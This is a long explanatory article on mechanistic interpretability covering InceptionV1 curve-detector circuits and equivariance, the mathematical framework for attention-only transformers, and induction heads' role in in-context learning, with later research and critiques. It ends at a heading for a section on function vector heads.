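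If one late detector's orientation is 90 degrees from another's, its weights are nearly the same grids rotated by 90 degrees and attached to early detectors that are also 90 degrees further round. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance, after a mathematical term for functions that satisfy

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of ten curve activations, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn. The left side is the list of activations after rotating the patch. The right side is the list for the original patch, with each activation moved one place along. For the curve detectors, the two sides are approximately equal. The matching rule for the weights is W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T rotates both neurons by the same amount, so a weight depends only on the two neurons' relative orientation.

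Suppose there were exactly ten early and ten late detectors, with 25 weights for each pair. Anyone who understood the 250 weights into one late detector could work out the rest of the 2,500 by rotation. Across the whole curve circuit, equivariance reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

The same idea explains how a circle detector can use curves. It takes input from curve detectors in every orientation, each at the matching place around the circle, so its response doesn't change when the picture turns. Olah and colleagues found related families for colour and size, and mirror-image pairs in the middle layers.

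To check whether they were fooling themselves, they also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and predicted that it would learn the families they had identified in InceptionV1. Its accuracy was very poor because they had made no effort to tune it, but it did learn curve detectors, boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors. The prediction could have failed, though curves and boundaries are fairly obvious things for an image classifier to learn.

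Natural equivariance is never exact. Some families have missing members, a neuron may be wired slightly differently from the others, and finding a family can require examining many neurons. The team chose four detectors with even spacing and clean weights for its clearest diagrams of the curve circuit.

### A curve detector written by hand

If the team understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. Chris Olah built the first version, and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. In his 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The program set the weights based on the team's account of how curve detection works, without gradient descent. Olah called it a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of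 what it does, without copying its code.

*Curve Circuits* compares the natural and handwritten curve detectors by showing them the same drawn curves. The handwritten detectors approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to changes in colour and texture. That makes sense, because the natural circuit gradually adds neurons for texture and colour as it builds up shapes, while the handwritten version implements mainly the core idea of lines and curves.

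The natural circuit has about 50,000 parameters, so a short program that reproduces much of its behaviour is impressive. A mistaken account of the weights would probably not have produced working curve detectors. But the two networks could respond similarly to drawn curves while computing their responses differently. The main evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from reading its weights, and the handwritten network makes that reading much harder to dismiss as just a plausible story.

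### Months of work on ten neurons

The team first estimated that the curve family would take a week to understand, but they spent months on it. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and *Curve Circuits* came out about two and a half years later, although the team worked on much else in between. If every ten neurons took three months, one team would need 250 years to study all 10,000 in InceptionV1.

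Nobody proposed to study every neuron as closely as the curve detectors. According to *Curve Detectors*, the team understood the basics of the curve family at first glance from feature visualizations and photographs, and such a look is usually enough to identify a neuron's main function. The team spent months checking that first impression and working out the details. This work also produced methods that can be used on other neurons, such as testing them with synthetic images and removing a neuron's behaviour by editing its circuit.

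A quick look at a neuron is most reliable when somebody has already checked similar cases thoroughly. Curves were a favourable case to check, partly because most of the circuit repeats the same pattern at different rotations. In his talk, Olah listed scaling as an open question. He suggested finding larger structures that group many circuits together, or studying only the differences between a new network and one already understood.

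### Later work on the same neurons

Gorton (2024) returned to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers and repeating the tests with drawn curves. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into more directions than the layer has neurons. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron responded to.

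Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double feature shrank and the single ones grew. This fits the idea that the network stores two curve features in one neuron, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty itself might favour the split.

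Gorton presented these as examples rather than a systematic survey. The curve results also came from only one of the parallel branches into which InceptionV1 divides the layer. In a follow-up, autoencoders trained on all branches found no feature that lay entirely within that branch. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The features Gorton found remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on a single branch will miss others.

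Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the ten neurons and Gorton's larger set of features break up something continuous. Cammarata is one of the authors. Their method lets a single feature occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. When they applied it to InceptionV1, one such feature stayed active for curves in every orientation, and its position within those dimensions showed which way the curve faced. As a curve turns through a full circle, this position moves around a closed loop, which they describe as a sum of waves:

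m(θ) ≈ Σ ( a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ ),  ω = 1, 2, 3, …

The first wave repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59 per cent of the variation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12 per cent. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some families in the 2020 equivariance article repeat after half a turn.

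On this account, the number of curve detectors depends partly on the tool. An autoencoder that can only use single directions has to divide the circle into slices, and a larger one can make finer slices. The new method's result may also depend on the tool, since the method allows multidimensional features and enough waves can describe any loop, so Fel and colleagues compared their result with a random baseline. The original description of the circuit holds either way, because ReLU still acts on each of the ten neurons separately and the weights still connect them as the team described. The newer work mainly challenges the idea that each orientation is a separate feature.

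Other researchers have tried to automate the search for families, which took the original team much effort. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict, from one image, the activations for transformed versions of it. In mixed3b, this groups related features into families and separates curves from lines by how they respond to the transformations. Nobody has yet used such tools to explain the whole network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists automated interpretation, and a way to view all the features at once, as next steps towards understanding InceptionV1 at a larger scale.

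## The 2021 mathematical framework for small transformers

The circuits team could trace the curve detectors because most of the neurons involved had a clear meaning and a small grid of weights connected each pair. When Elhage and colleagues turned to language models, they lacked much of this. Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information from one token to another, have no counterpart in InceptionV1. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. MLP layers do contain neurons, but the team had trouble forming hypotheses about them, except about 5 per cent of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Nanda later wrote in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the idea of one feature per neuron mostly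 holds for InceptionV1 but at best slightly for transformers.

The team had made faster progress on attention heads, so they removed the MLP layers and studied transformers with only attention. They started with models that had no layers, then one, then two. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream with 768 dimensions, and each head worked with 64 dimensions.

They also left out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Both can mostly be folded into the neighbouring weights, except that layer normalisation divides each token's vector by a number that depends on the vector itself, which changes how much each part of the calculation counts from token to token.

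The rest of the framework is a way of rewriting these models. The rewritten version gives exactly the same outputs and would be far too slow to run, but its parts are easier to interpret.

### A sum that every layer reads

Let t be a list with a 1 at the present token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the first residual stream vector, x₀ = W_E t. Each layer then reads the stream and adds its output:

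x₁ = x₀ + (outputs of the heads in layer 1)

x₂ = x₁ + (outputs of the heads in layer 2)

At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the last vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, and each layer reads from it and writes to it by matrix multiplication. If one layer writes with the matrix W_O and a later layer reads with W_I, the product W_I W_O describes how the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, no matter how many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights.

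Two layers can also avoid interacting by using different directions in the stream. Information stays in the stream until another layer removes it by writing its negative, and the team saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to free up space. Space is probably scarce, because an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. This is one reason the team multiplied out the weights on either side of the stream instead of trying to interpret the stream directly.

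Because layers read and write only by matrix multiplication, the framework predicts that the stream's coordinates, like those of a word embedding, should not be special. Other researchers found that in real models they are. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. A later experiment, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supported this by using plain stochastic gradient descent to train a small language model, whose coordinates were not special. The framework describes the architecture correctly but doesn't account for the training process.

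### What an attention head computes

Textbooks describe an attention head in three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token j, v_j = W_V x_j. For each token i, it averages the values of that token and the ones before it, using weights A_ij that add up to one. It then multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the stream at i. Altogether,

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

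Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The sign ⊗ means that A and W_O W_V multiply the data on different sides. The attention pattern A mixes vectors from different positions, while W_O W_V applies the same linear map to the vector at every position.

The attention pattern comes from a query vector W_Q x_i for the token that receives information and a key vector W_K x_j for each token that might supply it. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

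score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Softmax turns the scores for each i into the weights A_ij.

In these formulas the four matrices appear only in pairs, so queries, keys and values are just intermediate steps. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where a head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines the effect of attending there.

The heads in a layer also work independently. Standard code joins their results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look interdependent. But multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the outputs gives the same answer.

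The team suggested a thought experiment to justify studying the two pairs separately. The model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the difficulty is in understanding how the model computes the patterns.

### From no layers to one

A model with no layers can only multiply the two remaining matrices:

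T = W_U W_E

A zero-layer transformer predicts the next token from the present token alone, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which produces these predictions, also appears in the formula for every larger transformer, where it tends to cover pairs that more general rules miss. However, *Bigram Subnetworks* found that in full language models with up to a billion parameters, the small set of weights that best reproduces bigram predictions is concentrated in the first MLP layer. Full models therefore seem to do much of their bigram prediction in MLP layers, which the framework leaves out.

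With one layer of attention, the model is a product of three steps:

T = W_U · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · W_E

Id stands for the residual stream passing through unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The team called this path expansion. Each term is a complete path from an input token to the output, so a model with 12 heads has 13 paths, one direct and one through each head. Because the paths' contributions add up, researchers can study each one separately.

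Each head's path involves two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any present token and any earlier one. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, shows how attending to an earlier token changes the logit of every possible next token. Together they describe patterns of three tokens that Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, written "A … B C". In "Israel … K nes", for example, the head attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

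Some skip-trigrams reflect how the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Splitting a three-token pattern into two tables causes a predictable kind of mistake. Each entry involves only two of the tokens, so a head's effect has roughly the form

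f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where a is the earlier token, b the present one and c the next. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". With invented numbers, let the attention be 0.5 in both cases and the OV entry 4 for both continuations. "Mind" and "bay" then each gain 2 after "in" and 2 after "at", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

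The team often saw errors like this in the weights but didn't measure how much they worsened the model's predictions. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* explains that a single head's OV circuit can't avoid them because its output depends only on the earlier token. When a model has more such patterns to learn than it has heads, it may spread the patterns over several heads.

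The tables are also enormous. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's OV and QK circuits have 2.5 billion entries apiece, so a layer of 12 heads has 60 billion. A single head's W_O and W_V together contain fewer than 100,000 numbers. Path expansion makes the weights readable by turning a compact description into a very long one. Elhage and colleagues compared the result to understanding a giant linear regression, where there is no mystery about the algorithm but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

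### What skip-trigrams leave out

A one-layer model is not mathematically equivalent to a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams, though some readers took the team to be claiming that it is. The LessWrong post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* shows this with an example that has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Whether T or F follows Q depends on the first two letters together. Knowing only one of them leaves the odds at 50 per cent, so adding up skip-trigrams can't solve the task.

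Two attention heads can together choose between T and F based on whether a string contains A or B and whether it contains C or D. The first head has a very high attention score for B and writes nothing when it attends there. If the string contains no B, it attends to C or D and writes T or F. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but writes the opposite answers. This works because each head's attention weights must add up to one, so attending to B prevents the first head from attending to anything else.

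Olah agreed that the example was useful and described it as competition between skip-trigrams, but said the paper hadn't meant to claim that they were independent. He compared them to molecules competing to bind to a protein, where each has a real binding strength but a stronger one can block a weaker one. The post's author concluded, more pessimistically, that nobody can tell what an entry in these tables does without knowing which other tokens tend to appear nearby. For example, a head might have a skip-trigram that makes sense in news articles but switch it off in computer code by attending to a programming keyword.

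The mathematical point is correct. It weakens the claim that one can read the model's behaviour directly from large entries in the tables, although the formula for T remains exact. Its practical effect is less clear. Participants in a research programme tested trained models and found skip-trigrams a fair but not excellent description of them.

### Measuring copying

In one-layer models, most heads use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to an earlier token and make that token more likely to come next, usually only where it would be plausible. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without searching through billions of entries.

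An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is an OV circuit, v is a weighted group of tokens, such as plural words. A positive λ means attending to tokens in the group raises the logits of the group as a whole. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones. This matched what the team saw when they inspected the tables.

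Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens and this OV circuit:

−1  2
−3  4

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its top left entry shows that the first token makes itself less likely. This can happen when the eigenvectors aren't at right angles to each other. The team also looked at the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on itself, and at how often a token raised its own logit more than any other token's. These measures supported the same conclusion, but the team didn't consider any of them a complete definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copied the gender, number or tense of nearby words instead of the words themselves, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as copying.

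### Two layers and the induction head

For two layers, path expansion gives the direct path, one path through each of the 24 heads, and one path through each pair of heads in different layers:

(A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E)

There are 144 such pairs. Each acts like an extra attention head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so the team called them virtual attention heads.

A second-layer head can use what a first-layer head wrote in three ways:

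- Q-composition: the first head's output helps form the second head's query, and so affects what the present token attends to.
- K-composition: the first head's output helps form the keys, and so affects which earlier tokens match the query.
- V-composition: the first head's output becomes part of the information that the second head moves. This produces the virtual heads.

To check whether the virtual heads mattered, the team recorded the attention patterns and kept them fixed. They then ran the model again, saving each head's output without adding it to the stream. In the next run they inserted the saved outputs, which restored paths through one head but not through two. The change in loss between successive runs showed how much paths through one more head contributed. The virtual heads made little difference in this model, and most of the reduction in loss came from individual heads in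 the second layer.

The second-layer heads that stood out, which the team called induction heads, rely on K-composition. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and a text that has already mentioned the Dursleys reaches a second "D".

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "urs", it copies information about "D" into the residual stream, so the vector there now also records that the previous token was "D".
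2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "D". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "urs" represents "D". The two match, and the head attends to "urs".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

At the next position, the same steps favour "ley". If the present token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds very little. In symbols, when the previous-token head attends perfectly, the attention score contains the term

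(W_E t_i)ᵀ W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁ (W_E t_j₋₁)

The head compares the current token t_i with the token before position j. If the product of the matrices has its largest values where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of t_i.

One layer isn't enough to build an induction head, because a key computed directly from a token such as "urs" contains nothing about the token before it. Models that keep information about position in the residual stream have a second way to build induction heads, but the team's models added that information only when computing queries and keys.

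A head that had memorised common word pairs could produce similar attention patterns in ordinary text. The team therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Statistics about English don't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which is strong evidence that they follow a general rule.

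They also tested the mechanism with eigenvalues. If the account is right, an induction head needs a QK term that matches identical tokens and an OV circuit that copies them, and both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. The test was not circular, even though the team had originally picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, because strong K-composition could just as easily have come with negative eigenvalues.

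### The library bug

To find out which heads worked together, the team measured how much the second head reads from what the first one writes. For K-composition, the score is

C = ‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ · ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The published diagram showed one first-layer head strongly connected to several induction heads and almost nothing else. The team concluded that most heads were not involved in any significant composition.

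The diagram was wrong because of a faulty shortcut in the code. Olah had written a library that avoided working with huge matrices by using properties such as AB and BA having the same non-zero eigenvalues. The code also treated AB and BA as having the same Frobenius norm, which isn't always true. For example, suppose A turns (x, y) into (y, 0) and B turns (x, y) into (x, 0). Applying B and then A always gives zero, but applying A and then B gives (y, 0), so the two products have different norms.

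As a result, the library measured how much an induction head's query draws on the directions the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads do this, so the faulty score highlighted them and hid other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition elsewhere, but the connection to the previous-token head remains just as important. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which may let them match longer passages.

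The bug affected only this diagram, and the random-token test doesn't depend on the diagram. But the team had chosen the model because it looked like the simplest case, and Olah later acknowledged that they had misunderstood its induction heads. The three steps above are therefore best seen as the minimal version of the mechanism. At least two heads in this model do something more complicated.

Even without the bug, a few directions with large weights can dominate the score, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They repeated the comparison on a public two-layer attention-only model with a measure that depends only on how much the two heads' directions overlap, not on the size of the weights. This measure clearly identified the connections from two previous-token heads to the strongest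 induction head, while the original score picked out only one of these connections and gave relatively high values to many other pairs of heads.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, kept the original score but worked out what chance would produce. The average of C² for a randomly oriented pair is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, so a typical score in a model with 768 dimensions is about 0.036. Wang calculated the score for every pair of components in seven models and found that 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs overlapped either much more or much less than expected by chance. The strongest connections included the known induction circuits, although the method wasn't designed to look for them. When Wang removed one group of closely connected heads, the model lost 94.7 per cent of its ability to copy from context. A high score therefore seems to be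 a good sign that heads work together, but only an intervention like this one shows that the model uses the connection.

### The part without MLP layers

In a standard transformer with a residual stream of d dimensions, the four attention matrices in each block together contain about 4d² weights. The MLP layer has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, for a total of 8d². Because the framework leaves out MLP layers, it omits about two thirds of the parameters in each block. Elhage and colleagues thought they could explain even less than the remaining third, since many attention heads use the output of MLP layers or produce output for them.

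The equations do extend some way into MLP layers. In a model with one block, the input to the neurons, before their activation function, is

(W_I W_E) + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

where W_I contains the neurons' incoming weights. The first term shows how strongly the present token excites each neuron, and the others show the effect of earlier tokens that each head attends to. The neurons' effect on the logits is also a simple product of matrices if no further layer follows. But the activation function between these two steps isn't linear, so path expansion can't continue through it. Someone has to work out what each neuron represents, as the team had done for InceptionV1, and this is where they had little success. Olah still called MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness in February 2023. The team suspected superposition was to blame.

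The framework is therefore a fairly complete theory of models that nobody uses in practice, but it has been useful for full transformers because their attention heads read from and write to the residual stream in the same way. Large models also contain induction heads that use K-composition.

### What researchers still use

The split between QK and OV has lasted well. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features with directions d_a and strengths s_a. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, apart from bias and error terms:

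score = Σ_a,b s_a s_b (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

where a runs over the features at the present token and b over those at the earlier one. This is the 2021 calculation with learned features in place of tokens, so it can include what MLP layers have written to the stream.

Their earlier method had also relied on fixed attention patterns. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", they could use it to show that the model predicted "Sally" by attending to the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. With the new method, they listed the pairs of features responsible. The method explains attention scores better than attention itself, because a token's attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, as in the ACQT example.

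K-composition has also helped explain attention unrelated to repeated text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) noticed a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. The words alone didn't explain this. They found that an earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features related to Zambia at the "a", and the later head used those features in its keys. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

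Other recent work uses individual parts of the framework:

- *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) ranks heads by a version of the K-composition score that accounts for the layers between them, and relies on separate interventions to establish cause and effect.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the directions that carry a given feature in a head's queries and keys.
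- *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still studies small models without MLP layers, and switches off particular kinds of composition to see which ones a two-layer model needs.

The idea that has held up worst is that a single head is a natural unit to interpret. The algebra shows only that the heads' outputs are added together, which doesn't mean that each head has one job. Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three apparently unrelated jobs. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one.

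A job can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, which makes it less reliable to study QK and OV circuits separately. These results were preliminary, but *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports similar evidence. In small transformers trained on tasks made of several independent parts, some heads specialised in one part, some worked together on a single part, and others contributed to several parts.

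## Induction heads from two-layer models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues had worked out how an induction head continues a repeated sequence, but only in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, though they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

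### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Many researchers test it with few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new case. Others measure how much better a model predicts text as it gets further into a document. Olsson and colleagues chose the latter because it doesn't depend on which tasks the researchers pick. Their score is

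score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

averaged over 10,000 pieces of text. A more negative score means more in-context learning, so the figures below give the size of the improvement. An improvement of 0.4 nats, the unit of loss, means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The two positions were fairly arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results. Olsson and colleagues admitted that the score doesn't isolate any particular behaviour, though they thought that overall loss correlates on average with few-shot performance. Much of the later dispute is about whether the score is informative about few-shot learning.

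### Following 34 models through training

The team studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. Six "full-scale" models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team had 200 snapshots of each small model from different points in training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

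Weights are much harder to check in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They scored each head on whether it attended to the token that should come next (prefix matching) and whether it raised that token's logit (copying). These tests agreed well with measures computed from the weights in small attention-only models, but they don't reveal how a head works in large models.

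Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and somewhat earlier in the small models. The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also showed a small bump, which is striking because the curve averages over so many kinds of prediction that most new abilities don't visibly change it. The team called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

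After the change, the models were much better at finishing "Dursleys" on the first page of *Harry Potter* once the name had appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would be, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Causal evidence from small models

Coincidence in time doesn't establish cause, so the team altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In "smeared key" models, each head h can mix the key at position j with the key just before it:

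new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_j₋₁

The model learns α, and σ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can form induction heads without a previous-token head. One-layer models went through the phase change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence that something requiring information about the previous token causes the improvement, but weaker evidence that induction heads specifically cause it, since smeared keys could help with other patterns too.

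The most direct test was ablation, or removing heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues deleted one head's output at a time while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The team attributed this increase to the model having more left to gain from copying once it had become worse at ordinary prediction.

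The weights supported the same conclusion. In the two-layer attention-only model, the team knew how induction heads worked and saw no other plausible source of the improvement. The only other candidate was simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and show little in-context learning.

Small models with MLP layers gave similar ablation results, but the team considered the results only suggestive. In-context learning in these models could also come from attention heads and MLP layers working together, in which case removing a head doesn't show how much it contributed.

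### The weaker case for large models

The team had no ablations for the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes more compute, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much.

That left the timing of the phase change as the main evidence, and with only 15 snapshots, two events can easily seem simultaneous. They could also share a cause. For example, the models might be learning how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Over 75 per cent of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, but Olsson and colleagues warned against assuming that induction heads accounted for all of it. They also noted that a constant score after the change doesn't mean that the mechanism stayed the same.

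They then looked for induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One head helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the next word to be translated in an earlier version of the sentence. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with the 25 per cent or so expected if attention were spread evenly over the four types. Both heads also passed the random-token test for induction.

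A head could do all this by matching similar meanings instead of identical tokens. That would be a natural extension of the two-layer mechanism, but the team couldn't trace it in the weights. A few chosen examples are also weak evidence of how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

The last argument, from continuity, was that small and large models looked alike on every measurement, so the simplest guess was that they worked alike. But one of those similarities should have raised doubts about the score, because after the phase change it was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The score excludes the first ten tokens, where large models gained most of their advantage, so it probably misses much of what makes them good at learning from a prompt.

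### Reproductions and a stricter test

Olsson and colleagues published two outside reproductions alongside their paper. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the behavioural definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only models. Redwood also replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule for finding exact matches, which recovered about 65 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. Allowing longer matches recovered another 10 per cent.

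Redwood later tested the whole mechanism in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation with the corresponding activations from another text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly get worse. In a two-layer model with two induction heads, scrambling both heads' outputs this way raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 where induction tends to help. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of that gap it closed.

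The standard account closed only 35 per cent of the gap. Tested separately, its claims about what forms the query, the key and the value recovered 51, 79 and 90 per cent respectively. The figure for the whole account rose to 76 per cent when the researchers included the average effects of other first-layer heads and let queries and keys use the last three tokens. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Including this raised the figure to 86 per cent, or 91 per cent with a less specific explanation.

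Some of the original paper's authors had guessed roughly how badly the simple account would do, so the result didn't surprise them. It still shows that a diagram can look correct and leave out a lot, even for a model this small.

Later ablations confirm that induction heads matter for repetition in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A three-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest induction head clearly hurt copying in three small public models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. Other induction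 heads may compensate for a missing one, but the MLP result supports the team's caution about interpreting ablations in full transformers.

### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads appear:

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens seen when the induction heads appear, B the number of sequences in each update, C the length of each sequence, and T a constant. If B doubles, the heads appear after about 55 per cent more tokens but fewer updates. The formula does not include model size, and it held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

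This weakens the continuity argument. The full-scale models used the same context length and, early in training, the same number of tokens per update, so they should have formed induction heads at about the same time whatever else they were learning. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads depend on repetition in the data. The heads grew stronger when more of the text contained repeated pairs of tokens, and they never formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

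In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. In natural text, by contrast, longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. One likely reason is that longer stretches of natural text contain more repetition to learn from. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues also proved that training in their simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these accounted for the induction head.

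### Function vector heads

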